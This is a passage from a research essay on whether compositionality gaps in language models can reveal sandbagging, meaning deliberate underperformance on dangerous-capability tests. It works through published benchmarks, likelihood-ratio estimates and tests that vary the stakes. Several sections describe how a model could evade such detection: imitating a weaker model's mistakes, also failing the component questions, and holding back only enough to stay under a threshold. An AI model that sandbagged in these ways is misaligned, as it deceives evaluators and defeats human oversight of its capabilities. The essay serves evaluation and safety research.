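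| 2, 4 or 6 facts, more training | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| 2, 4, 6 or 8 facts, more training | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

The failure rate on eight-fact questions hardly moved until the training included them. The untrained model's results for six and eight facts come from 38 and 37 questions, so a change of 5 or 10 points in those columns could be chance. Another table in the paper gives slightly different rates for some of the same conditions, such as 66.7% instead of 69.8% for the untrained model on four facts.

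A more serious problem is that the models may have trained on the test questions. The training set for two and four facts has 120 questions, exactly as many as the benchmark contains at those lengths. The larger training sets, with 210 and 300 questions, match the benchmark in the same way, and the paper describes no separate set of test questions. Memorisation would explain why the gains were large on trained lengths and small elsewhere, but it doesn't easily explain why imitating the correct answers to the same questions barely helped.

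Some of the gain could also come from learning how to phrase an answer. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that passed the same kind of automatic check the researchers used in the test, and that check often rejected this model's correct answers. The paper also reports low failure rates for a Llama model after the same training, but gives no rates from before training, so it's impossible to say how much the Llama model improved.

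### Practising the parts or practising the whole

*Composition Collapse* trained models only on composed questions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared that with training on the separate steps. In one task, the model starts with the list [1, 2, 3]. A single step might be to insert 4 at position 2. In the composed version, the model must then delete the item at position 0, insert 5 at position 1, and give the final list.

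Reinforcement learning on single steps improved performance on those steps but often did little for composed tasks. Training on composed tasks improved performance on them and mostly preserved or improved the single steps too. The two kinds of training differed most on tasks where the model had to work through separate branches and then merge their results. All the models could do the individual steps almost perfectly, but the accuracy of those trained only on single steps soon fell to near zero as the composed tasks grew. These models could write out their work, so the difficulty of combining steps isn't limited to latent composition.

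Training on composed problems sometimes transfers to longer ones better than *Composition Collapse* suggests. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on problems that join two existing ones, then tested on problems that join three. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy after this training, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. Models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters gained 10 to 27 percentage points over the same baseline.

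Studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if it has seen no examples of combining them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that Yuan and colleagues taught models separate functions, such as *f* and *g*, without showing them *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn the combination. But *Select and Improve* (2026) reports an experiment with chained maths problems in which reinforcement learning helped only if the model had seen two-part examples during fine-tuning. Without those examples, the model made no progress on chains of three to five parts, although it could solve the individual parts.

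## What written reasoning changes

Once a model has written "Hamlet takes place in Denmark", the bridge entity is part of its input, so the second hop can start from the first layer. "Denmark" is then available before the layers that retrieve capitals, and the upper layers don't need a second copy of the fact that Copenhagen is Denmark's capital.

Writing matters most for facts that the model has seen only in isolation. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes teaching invented facts to several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. When the models had to combine facts without written reasoning, they failed with two invented facts but could succeed with one invented fact and one real one. Similarly, the small transformers in earlier experiments often couldn't use a fact as a second hop if they had never seen it in a composed example.

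Writing doesn't tell the model which steps to take, though. On AgentCoMa, large gaps remained even though every model wrote out its steps.

### From a few sentences to long reasoning

The double-gate study tested how many failures disappear when a model can reason at length. *Composition Collapse* reports results for Qwen3-8B, a small model with a reasoning mode that evaluators can turn on or off. With the mode on, the model could write up to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning before answering.

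| Facts in the question | Failures recovered | Failure rate, mode off | Failure rate, mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 of 18 (72%) | 57% | 28.6% |
| 6 | 7 of 10 (70%) | 77% | 18.8% |
| 8 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 92% | 23.1% |

(The 77% is calculated from results for the separate types of question. For eight facts, another table in the paper gives 100% instead of 92%.)

Failures rise steeply with the number of facts when the reasoning mode is off, but hardly vary when it is on. The paper concludes from this that most of the failures came from too little computation while the model was answering.

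The recovery figures cover only 32 failures, of which the model fixed 23. They also seem to omit some failures, since they include only 18 on four-fact questions, while the results by question type imply 25. The others may be missing because the model recalled facts less consistently in reasoning mode (82.3% of the time, down from 87.7%). The flat pattern is also uncertain because the samples are small. A rate of 18.8% probably means 3 failures in 16 questions, which is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 45%.

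The benefit of long reasoning depended heavily on the type of question. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B failed 24 of the 26 questions (92%) that asked it to put events in order. With it on, the model failed only 4% of them. But long reasoning barely helped on questions about which events came after a given one. The model failed 53.1% of these with the mode on, compared with 59% (13 of 22) of the four-fact and six-fact versions with the mode off.

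Some of those remaining failures may come from flawed questions. The paper's example asks which of four events happened after the signing of Magna Carta in 1215: the Black Death, the fall of the Roman Empire, the invention of the printing press or the Norman Conquest. The Black Death and the printing press both came later, and so did the fall of the Roman Empire, if that means Constantinople in 1453 and not Rome in 476. If the answer key doesn't allow for this, extra reasoning won't help.

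Even with the mode off, the standard prompt asked for one to four sentences of reasoning, so the test compares a little written reasoning with a lot. A few sentences were enough to write down two dates and compare them, and Qwen3-8B made no mistakes on the two-fact questions. Sorting eight events takes eight dates and many comparisons, which is hard to fit into four sentences.

A second test prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no such mode, to think step by step. Its failure rate fell from 69.8% to 39.3% on four-fact questions but only from 78.9% to 68.8% on six-fact questions, and it didn't improve on two-fact questions. The model also recalled individual facts less reliably under this prompt, so only 28 four-fact questions passed the gates, compared with 53 before. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the different set of questions.

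### Finding the steps and carrying them out

Meng and colleagues compared giving Gemma 3 27B the component questions with telling it to "think step by step", which leaves the model to work out those questions itself. When the model knew both components but got the combined question wrong, supplying the component questions helped considerably, while telling it to think step by step helped much less. Supplying the component questions also worked better across the full set of questions.

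Meng and colleagues suggest that the model's own reasoning may not follow the steps that the question requires. This is plausible and resembles the garage problem, where the hard part was noticing that the tools needed sorting. But the comparison favours the supplied questions, because the answer to the second one is also the answer to the whole question. A fairer test would supply the component questions without answers and let the model write the rest. The researchers don't propose their method for practical use, since someone has to know the right component questions in advance.

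### How far models get without writing

The most recent models can combine many more facts internally than the models in the earlier sections. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without chain of thought (CoT) on 37 sets of tasks from a suite called Think Fast. The researchers told the model to give its final answer as the first token of its reply, and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions in the "N-hop lookup" set, including those with chains of ten hops.

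The suite's time estimates use scores corrected for guessing. The usual formula is:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Chance is the accuracy of random guessing. With four options it is 25%, so a model that gets 62.5% right has a corrected score of 50%. A perfect score stays at 100%, so guessing can't explain Astra's result. However, the write-up doesn't describe the lookup questions. If the prompt contains all the links in the chain, the task doesn't test whether the model can combine facts stored in its weights.

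The researchers also estimated Astra's *time horizon* without written reasoning, meaning how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra did so well on many of the tasks that they had to add ten imaginary sets of longer ones and assume it would fail them all. Astra still did badly on some short puzzles, solving 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which are similar number grids.

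Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 questions to test stored facts more directly. Several of the questions build on one another. The shortest requires the model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in that inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description.

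| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| by name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| the same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| the same, but through the city where Einstein was born | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The last step requires only the fact that Einstein was born in Ulm, yet adding it cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%. Astra can very probably give that fact when asked directly, so this looks like an ordinary compositionality gap in a frontier model, appearing after several more hops than in older models. Subramani doesn't report separate results for the component questions, so a conditional failure rate can't be calculated. He estimates that Astra can handle about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. He calls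 the study unsystematic, and the questions in the table are some of his favourites.

Astra's perfect ten-hop score and its trouble with Einstein's birthplace show that the number of hops is a poor measure of difficulty. An evaluator can't assume that a model's limit on one kind of chain applies to another.

Astra's improvement may come from its architecture. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that Astra loops through some of its layers, though OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of this design. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studies the same approach as a remedy for failures to combine stored facts. Subramani suspects that looping helps because the model gets several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers and can pass back far more information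 than fits in one written token. He says OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to the model's greater general intelligence. Nobody outside the company can test whether looping is responsible by comparing Astra with an otherwise identical model that doesn't loop.

### Meaningless tokens that help

Some models answer more accurately if the prompt contains meaningless text between the question and the answer, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. Researchers call this text *filler tokens*. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested them on two large open-weight models.

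| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| A chain of equations with invented variable names | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

(The first three rows give an example of each task.)

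Dots, numbers and letters in alphabetical order all worked about equally well as filler, so its content doesn't seem to matter much. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help at all. The effect also varies by model. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the last-letter task and not at all on addition.

Unlike a written "Denmark", a dot can't carry a result back to the first layer, because the model reads the same dot whatever it has just worked out. But each dot gives the model another position at which to process the question, and later positions can read the results through attention. Filler therefore adds room to work without lengthening the longest chain of steps. Yet it doubled accuracy on the equations, where each step depends on the one before. This suggests that the models don't make full use of their layers when they answer immediately.

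Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the models were computing at the dots. In the tungsten task, the first number usually appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, the sum was missing but both numbers were still there, so the model had retrieved both facts and failed to combine them.

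The researchers then checked whether the answer depends on this content. They took the stored results at the dots from one question and inserted them into another that added the same number to a different fact. With 100 dots, the model switched to the first question's answer 13% of the time, and that answer generally became much more likely.

They also built a procedure to infer the hidden intermediate values without being given the correct ones. A second language model interprets the words and numbers that the logit lens finds, and it identified the values in 82 to 94% of cases. The tests used tasks chosen for their simple intermediate values and questions the models had answered correctly. The procedure requires access to a model's internal state, which outside evaluators don't have for Astra.

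Filler can also help with chains of stored facts. Brauer and colleagues cite work by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that 500 counting tokens raised Astra's score on competition maths by 12 points, from a baseline of 77%. But just ten counting tokens lowered its score on one set of strategic questions by 14 points.

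These results complicate the idea of a test "without reasoning". Even when a test bans written steps, how much the model can compute still depends on what else is in the prompt. If a model fails a question but answers it correctly when the prompt also includes a row of dots, the first failure is hard to explain as a refusal to try.

### Reasoning forbidden, unused or unsuccessful

A wrong answer to a composed question can mean different things depending on whether the model was allowed to reason and whether it did.

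Sometimes the evaluator forbids written reasoning, as in the tests in which Astra had to answer with its first token and those in which Cacioli used single-letter replies. Evaluators can also switch off a reasoning model's reasoning, as Brauer and colleagues did by giving Kimi K2.5 an empty, already closed reasoning section. If a model fails without written reasoning but succeeds once it can write, the failure shows a limit on latent composition under those conditions.

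**Models can still fail when they reason in writing.** Written steps can't supply facts that the model lacks. On the four-hop questions from Gu and colleagues, the benefit of a chain of thought shrank as the models got more of the component questions wrong, and vanished when they got three of the four wrong. Writing reduced mistakes at every hop, but they remained more common in later hops. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply on longer problems even with a chain of thought, and attributes this to competition between mechanisms inside the model as the number of steps grows.

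A model can write out long reasoning and still sandbag, and the text might not reveal it. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging takes zero to three hops, and Astra can do that many without writing anything.

**The model could reason but doesn't.** Only this case resembles low effort in the sense of reasoning spent. The nearest example is in *Composition Collapse*, which tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three reply formats: answer-only, short reasoning, and plain text, where reasoning was neither requested nor ruled out. The model's final answers in plain text matched its answer-only answers on 58% of questions, but matched its short-reasoning answers on only 24%. When given the choice, the model seems to have mostly answered without working through the question, although the paper doesn't report how much it wrote.

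Even here, the model is probably not failing on purpose. Training on short factual questions with short answers could teach a model to reply briefly to any question that looks similar, even if it needs several steps. That habit would cause the same failures on questions about the telephone and the moon landing as on questions about dangerous skills. The model also declined to answer far less often when the prompt asked for one to four sentences of reasoning. We would expect this from a habit, but a model trying to fail would have no obvious reason to change its behaviour.

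## What a gap can and cannot show about effort

If a model answers both component questions correctly but gets the composed question wrong, even with room to write out its reasoning, an evaluator has some reason to suspect that it is holding back. How strong that reason is depends on how often models that aren't holding back fail in the same way, and the published figures allow a rough estimate.

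### The case for the diagnostic

When a model fails a question about breaking into computers, the usual innocent explanation is that it doesn't know enough about computers. That explanation is much less likely if the model answers the component questions correctly.

A model that hides an ability might also fail to recognise the harmless-looking parts of it. Suppose a model deliberately fails any question it recognises as part of planning a break-in. The composed question asks how an outsider could get from a company's public web form to its payroll records. Its component questions ask what a short piece of code does with an unusually long input, and which accounts can read a certain file. Programmers routinely ask such questions, so the model has little reason to fail them if the evaluator asks them in separate conversations. It would then show a large gap on break-ins and an ordinary one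 on everything else.

To avoid leaving that pattern, the model would have to fail the parts too. It could identify the larger task that a question about file permissions belongs to, or it could fail so many programming questions that it looks unusually weak for its size. Both are harder than failing a question that mentions payroll records.

This is a good reason to look at gaps, but it doesn't establish how large a gap has to be before it is suspicious. Clinicians who check whether a patient is exaggerating an impairment have an easier job because, as Cacioli explains, they can use multiple-choice questions, on which someone who really can't answer will score at chance. With four options that is 25%, so a patient who scores 5% on a long test must know many of the answers to avoid them. No such figure exists for a model that can't combine two facts. Evaluators have to estimate its expected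 failure rate from comparable models, whose measured rates range from almost zero to well over half.

### What one failure is worth

A *likelihood ratio* states how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. For a failed composed question whose components the model answered correctly, it is:

likelihood ratio = failure rate expected from a model that is holding back ÷ baseline conditional failure rate

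A ratio of 1 means that the failure says nothing either way. A higher ratio raises the odds that the model is holding back:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

AgentCoMa, the benchmark of everyday questions that need common sense and one arithmetic operation, can supply the baseline. Alazraki and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 70B got both components right on 90.0% of the 180 items (162) and the composed question right on 73.3% (132). Even if all 132 correct answers were among the 162, the model failed 30 composed questions whose components it got right, so its conditional failure rate is at least 30 ÷ 162, or 18.5%. For DeepSeek-R1 8B, a small reasoning model, the same calculation gives at least 68 ÷ 130, or 52.3%.

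The other two numbers are assumptions and do not come from any experiment. One is that a model holding back would fail 80% of these composed questions. The other is that, before the test, the evaluator sees a 1% chance that the model is holding back.

| | Baseline from Llama 3.3 70B | Baseline from DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate if holding back (assumed) | 80% | 80% |
| Baseline conditional failure rate | at least 18.5% | at least 52.3% |
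| Likelihood ratio of one failure | at most 4.3 | at most 1.5 |
| Probability of holding back before the test (assumed) | 1% | 1% |
| Probability after one failure | at most 4.2% | at most 1.5% |

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 models as capable as Llama 3.3 70B, 100 are by assumption holding back, and 80 of those fail the question. About 1,830 of the 9,900 honest models also fail it. Someone who accused every failing model of holding back would be right about 80 times in 1,910.

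Changing the 80% guess would make little difference. Even if a model holding back failed every time, the ratio couldn't exceed 1 divided by the baseline failure rate, which is 5.4 for Llama, the stronger model, and 1.9 for DeepSeek, the weaker one. The starting probability matters far more. If it is 10% instead of 1%, one failure raises the probability that the model is holding back to at most 32% with the Llama baseline and 15% with the DeepSeek one.

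The ratios are upper limits because the model may have answered some composed questions correctly after getting a component wrong. If Llama got the composed question right on all 18 such items, its conditional failure rate would be 29.6% and the ratio only 2.7.

The calculation changes a lot when honest models hardly ever fail the task. On MultiArith, an old set of two-step school problems, the baseline failure rate for a group of open-weight models was at most 3%. One failure would have a ratio of at least 27 and would raise a 1% suspicion to at least 21%. But a baseline this small is hard to measure. If the true rate is 1% instead of 3%, the ratio rises to 80, and it takes hundreds of questions to tell those two rates apart.

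Correct answers are also evidence about effort. With the Llama baseline, a model that is holding back answers a composed question correctly 20% of the time, and an honest model does so about 80% of the time, so one correct answer cuts the odds that the model is holding back to roughly a quarter of their previous value. An evaluator who records only failures will eventually suspect every model, because honest models also fail some questions.

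The baseline also has to come from outside the test where the model is suspected of holding back. If an evaluator measured it on the same model under the same conditions, any holding back would affect the baseline too.

### A model that holds back only as much as it needs to

The 80% figure is based on the assumption that a model's tendency to hold back is constant, but a model with a reason to underperform might do so only when it matters.

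*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* studies this with simulated agents instead of language models. An agent takes 50 tests of dangerous skills and gains from scoring high. The evaluators shut it down if its total score reaches a threshold, and otherwise release it to act freely for a further period. With a threshold of 1,000 points, the best strategy was to use the most dangerous option, worth 78 points on average, for roughly the first 5 to 10 tests and then mix in weaker ones. An agent that always used the most dangerous option would have reached the threshold after about 13 tests.

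The order of the failures therefore provides evidence beyond their number. The paper's statistical test can compare sandbagging with incompetence over a whole sequence of scores because the simulation specifies exactly how each kind of agent behaves, but evaluators of language models have no such specification.

A threshold can also lower the expected failure rate well below 80%. In the experiment mentioned at the start, the model learned that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. A model that normally scores 73% could meet that condition by failing about half of the questions, and the ratio for one failure, using the Llama baseline, would then be about 2.7. DeepSeek-R1 8B got only 34% of the composed questions right, so it could try its best and stay under the limit.

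### Why many failures can't simply be multiplied

The ratios for separate failures can be multiplied only if, for an honest model, failing one question makes it no more likely to fail the next. Failures to combine facts usually share causes, so five failures with a ratio of 4.3 each usually don't have a combined ratio of 4.3⁵, or about 1,500, which would raise a 1% suspicion to 94%.

Suppose an honest model has a blind spot. It fails 80% of composed questions on one topic in five, and 3% of those on the other topics. Its overall rate is about 18%, close to the minimum for Llama 3.3 70B. The evaluator picks a topic at random and asks five questions about it, and the model fails all five.

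- For the honest model, the probability of this is 0.2 × 0.8⁵ + 0.8 × 0.03⁵, or about 6.6%.
- For a model that holds back and fails each question 80% of the time, it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

The ratio is 5. Five failures on one topic are barely stronger evidence than one, because the first failure already suggested that the topic was a blind spot. Fifty more failures on that topic wouldn't raise the ratio above 5.

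Real models have plausible blind spots of this kind. For instance, if Alazraki and colleagues are right that questions mixing common sense with arithmetic are rare in training data, that would affect many AgentCoMa questions at once. The small transformers that couldn't use certain facts as a second hop are a clearer case. On questions that rely on such facts, an honest model would fail a hundred times in a row. Prompts and graders can also cause shared failures, since a confusing reply format or an automatic marker that rejects the model's phrasing affects the whole test.

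*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because the failure may come from unstable output, ambiguous wording or a mistake in extracting the answer. The paper proposes grouping similar test items into "capability slices" and looking for a stable pattern within each. This is a sensible way to rule out accidents, but it doesn't help much with the question of effort, because a blind spot also produces a stable pattern. Failures across largely unrelated topics and formats would be better evidence about effort than repeated failures within one slice.

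### Imitating a weaker model

The ratio compares a model that is holding back with an honest one, so it shrinks as the two become more alike. If a strong model copies the answers of Llama 3.3 70B, including its mistakes, it fails about 18.5% of the qualifying questions. Both its failures and its successes then have a ratio of 1.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a general version of this. Mahran describes each agent by which inputs it can tell apart. If a strong model can tell apart every input that a weaker one can, it has enough information to work out the weaker model's replies and give them every time. If it does, the two behave identically on every possible test, so no evaluator who sees only behaviour can distinguish them.

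The theorem shows that such imitation is possible in principle, not that it is easy. The strong model has to predict which composed questions the weaker one would get wrong, and get the matching component questions right whenever the weaker one would. A clumsy imitator might fail different questions from the weaker model, but that would show only that it isn't the model it resembles. Mahran points out that any behaviour is what some honest agent would produce. Behaviour is therefore evidence of concealment only together with an assumption about what honest agents do, which is the baseline in the likelihood ratio.

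Knowledge from outside the test can help. If an evaluator knows that a system has the size and training of Llama 3.3 70B, but it fails composed questions at the rate of DeepSeek-R1 8B, the right baseline is still Llama. Each failure then has a ratio of up to 2.8 (52.3 ÷ 18.5). An evaluator who has only the system's answers might compare it with the weaker model and find nothing unusual.

Mahran also shows, in a formal model, that an evaluator who flags every failure on a sufficiently thorough test catches all the honestly weaker models but misses a concealer that presents as the evaluator's equal. Flagging every compositionality gap could mislead in the same way. It would flag DeepSeek-R1 8B at least 68 times on AgentCoMa, with no sign that the model was holding back. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that models imitating weaker ones did evade detection methods that relied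 on behaviour alone.

### No gap doesn't mean full effort

A model that fails the component questions as well as the composed ones will show no gap. Suppose a model can answer every component and composed question on a 100-item test, but it recognises 40 of the items as dangerous and deliberately fails both kinds of question on them.

| What it fails on those 40 items | Both components right | Composed failures among those | Conditional failure rate |
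|---|---|---|---|
| Only the composed question | 100 items | 40 | 40% |
| The composed question and a component | 60 items | 0 | 0% |

The model gets 60% of the composed questions right either way. In the second row, it looks like a model that lacks some of the facts, and the measure meant to detect holding back gives it a perfect result. The stricter gates used to remove unstable recall wouldn't help, because they discard the same 40 items.

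The evaluator would have to compare the model's component accuracy with that of similar models to notice anything. The comparison might work if the component questions are easy and most models of that size answer them correctly. It works badly for specialised knowledge, because an honest model could easily lack the facts.

So the diagnostic's value depends heavily on whether the model recognises that the component questions relate to the ability it is hiding. It may not make that connection for questions about file permissions, but it probably will for one about growing a dangerous virus. Even when each question looks harmless, a model can hide its knowledge of a whole subject without working out where any question is leading. A gap is most useful for catching a model that hides an ability narrowly and doesn't deliberately fail the component questions too.

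### What "can" means

Cacioli defines sandbagging as deliberately suppressing a *demonstrated* capability. Correct component answers don't demonstrate that the model could have answered the composed question, and researchers mean different things by "could".

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats capability as the probability of solving a task within a given computing budget. When that probability is below a tiny threshold, the task is effectively impossible for the model. Above a higher threshold, the model can solve it reliably, and in between, its results vary a lot between attempts. A model that answers a composed question correctly in 3 of 10 attempts has shown that it can get the answer, but its next attempt will probably be wrong.

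*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires more consistency, counting a model as having a capability if its average performance across similar questions and prompts is clearly above a baseline and remains so when the wording changes slightly. By this standard, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly had a stable ability to combine dates, since changing the reply format changed its final answer on most questions in one test. The paper also separates *latent* abilities, which a better prompt or a change to the model's internal activity can bring out, from *absent* ones, which require training. The three capabilities that Hu and colleagues measure for a single step differ only in what the prompt supplies.

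Even a small change of prompt changes AgentCoMa scores. When Alazraki and colleagues had the models write out and answer their own follow-up questions, Llama 3.3 70B's score on the composed questions rose from 73.3% to 77.2%, and DeepSeek-R1 8B's rose from 34.4% to 40.6%. If component accuracy stayed the same, the likelihood ratios would rise to at most 5.6 for Llama and 1.8 for DeepSeek. But SimpleRL 32B's score fell from 66.7% to 57.2%, and Art 3B's fell from 33.9% to 20.0%. An evaluator who used one prompt for the baseline and the other for the suspected model could mistake the effect of the prompt for a sign of sandbagging.

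Claims about effort and claims about safety need different senses of "can". A model held back only if it could have succeeded under the conditions of the test. A developer who says a model is safe because it can't do something has to consider what anyone might get it to do with better prompts, added tools or fine-tuning. If a gap closes after a week of fine-tuning, that undermines the safety argument, but the model may still have been performing as well as it could before the fine-tuning.

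Guidance for evaluators from 2024 sorted failures by how easy they were to fix. *Spurious* failures have a simple fix that works on almost any task, such as repairing a bug that cuts off the instructions. *Real* failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. *Tradeoffs* are easy to fix on one task, but the fix may cause problems on others. For instance, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens before it finishes. Evaluators could correct spurious failures during the test or count them as successes. They were supposed to try to fix real failures using practice tasks, then leave any that remained uncorrected.

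This guidance describes the classes as informed guesses, and compositionality gaps show why the boundaries between them are hard to draw. If a model answers "Denmark" when it has to reply at once and "Copenhagen" when it can write a sentence first, the failure is spurious in a test that allows reasoning and real in a test of latent composition. Training can also fix failures that looked real, as reinforcement learning seems to have done in the double-gate study.

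The classes don't depend on intention. The spurious class includes ethical refusals and "laziness", such as doing part of a task and suggesting that somebody else do the rest. Deliberate underperformance might belong there too, because it may be just as easy to remove. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, training on a single correct demonstration restored the performance of every model that the researchers had built to hide its abilities, though they warn that real sandbagging may be harder to remove. So if a failure disappears after a little training, the model had most of what it needed, but the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model failed on purpose.

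### Reading intentions into failures

In July 2025, Summerfield and colleagues criticised researchers for seeing intention in behaviour that has a more ordinary explanation. One of their examples is a study in which models played chess against a strong computer opponent. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent. Those could just as well have been bad moves. The same problem arises when an evaluator treats a wrong answer to a composed question as a tactic.

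They also write that "Perfect behaviour is not an adequate null hypothesis." A null hypothesis is the explanation we assume unless the evidence counts against it. Models make mistakes because of odd inputs and randomness in their outputs, so an occasional failure needs no special explanation. For a compositionality gap, the null hypothesis is the baseline gap, which is at least 18.5% for a good model on AgentCoMa.

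In a well-known sandbagging study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects, and the models did. Summerfield's team objects that the same result would appear if models simply tend to follow instructions. Such an experiment can measure how often a model fails when told to, which might help to replace the assumed 80%. It can't replace the assumed 1%, because it doesn't measure how often models underperform without being told to.

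That probability may also vary between tests of the same model. The critics compare models to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly, which tells the audience little about how the actor behaves offstage. A model might hold back when a test's prompt resembles a story about a cunning machine and answer normally otherwise. The evaluator would then need a separate starting probability for each kind of test.

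The critique concerns the quality of the evidence, and it states explicitly that scheming by future models is possible and not necessarily unlikely. A preference for simple explanations doesn't settle the matter either, because inability can be the less likely explanation for a failure on tasks where honest models almost never fail.

Defining holding back by behaviour can avoid some of the argument about intentions. Under this definition, a model holds back if, with everything else the same, it fails more often when success would have bad consequences for it. An evaluator can test that without deciding whether the model has beliefs or desires. But a model that merely takes the stated consequences as a hint about what the user wants would also meet the definition.

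A different objection is that the search for intentions is a distraction, because underperformance matters whatever its cause. If poor prompting makes a dangerous model look safe and its developer releases it, the public faces the same danger as if the model had hidden the ability. Underperformance can also arise without anyone planning it. A developer might put far more work into training a model for profitable tasks than for safety research, and the model might then do safety research badly. A tool that looks for signs of deception would not detect this.

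On this view, the right response to a gap is to try to close it with better prompts, more room to reason or further training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* supports this in one respect, recommending that developers look into training models on examples like those in the test to guard against both sandbagging and weak elicitation.

This is convincing for a decision about whether to release a model. Once an evaluator has closed the gap, the model's dangerous ability is visible, and why it failed before makes little difference to what it can now do. The reason matters more for tests that nobody has repeated. An honest failure to combine facts about computer security suggests weaknesses in similar material, while a deliberate one would cast doubt on the model's results in biology and on any safety research it had done. At 4%, an accusation would almost certainly be wrong, but a few hours of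 better prompting would be worthwhile even if the model had been trying its best.

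## Further tests that help separate inability from holding back

One wrong answer is weak evidence about effort, but an evaluator can change the test and see whether the gap changes. For example, a warning about what happens to high scorers shouldn't much affect the answers of a model that can't combine two facts, but it could change the answers a lot if the model is holding back to avoid those consequences.

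### Changing the stakes

The evaluator asks the same component questions and the same composed questions twice. The first prompt is neutral. The second adds a consequence, for example that the developer will retrain any model that gets more than half of its answers right. Inability predicts small changes of about the same size on both kinds of question. If the model is hiding only the whole task, the drop should be concentrated in the composed questions. The measure is:

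excess drop = drop in composed accuracy − drop in component accuracy

Here is an invented example:

| | Neutral prompt | Prompt with consequences | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components right | 95% | 94% | −1 |
| Composed question right | 75% | 45% | −30 |
| Gap (points) | 20 | 49 | +29 |

The excess drop is 30 − 1 = 29 points, which is also how much the gap grew. A gap of 20 points would be ordinary on a benchmark like AgentCoMa. The other 29 points are harder to explain by inability, because the model and the questions haven't changed.

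The subtraction removes any baseline gap that stays constant. Suppose the model can't combine the facts in 20 of every 100 items. It fails those 20 under both prompts, so they add 20 points to both gaps and cancel out. The evaluator then doesn't need to estimate the baseline from other models. *Propensities Please* similarly measures changes in a gap to cancel general shifts in behaviour, though its gap is between behaviour with and without effective oversight.

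Unfortunately, constant holding back cancels out too. If a model treats every test as consequential, it fails the same questions under both prompts and its excess drop is zero. The excess drop is also zero if the model underperforms equally on the components and the composed questions, as when the components fall from 95% to 65% and the composed questions from 75% to 45%. The evaluator should look at both drops as well as the difference between them.

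An honest model can also show an excess drop. Composed questions are harder, so a distracting addition to the prompt, such as a sentence about retraining, may affect them more than the components. To measure how much the excess drop varies without any holding back, the evaluator needs several neutral versions of the prompt, including some with an extra sentence about something harmless. An excess drop of 29 points is far outside the normal range if neutral versions differ by −4 to 5 points, but it means little if neutral rewording can produce a drop of 25. Changing the prompt alone moved some AgentCoMa scores considerably.

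With 100 items, sampling error gives the 29 points a margin of roughly 14 points in either direction, if we treat the four scores as independent. It also helps to compare answers question by question. A net drop of 30 points could mean that 30 right answers became wrong, or that 45 right answers became wrong and 15 wrong ones became right, which looks more like instability.

### Stakes in published experiments

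The closest published experiment seems to be in Chaudhary (2026), *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*. Three models read a document about the test, then answered single-step arithmetic questions and multi-step school maths problems. In one version of the document, low scores would lead to "unlearning" (training that removes an ability), and in the other, scores above 50% would.

| | Arithmetic: low scores punished → high scores punished | School problems: low scores punished → high scores punished | Excess drop (points) |
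|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8% → 99.7% | 94.7% → 94.5% | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.8% → 97.8% | 93.2% → 93.8% | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2% → 93.8% | 96.0% → 93.7% | −2.1 |

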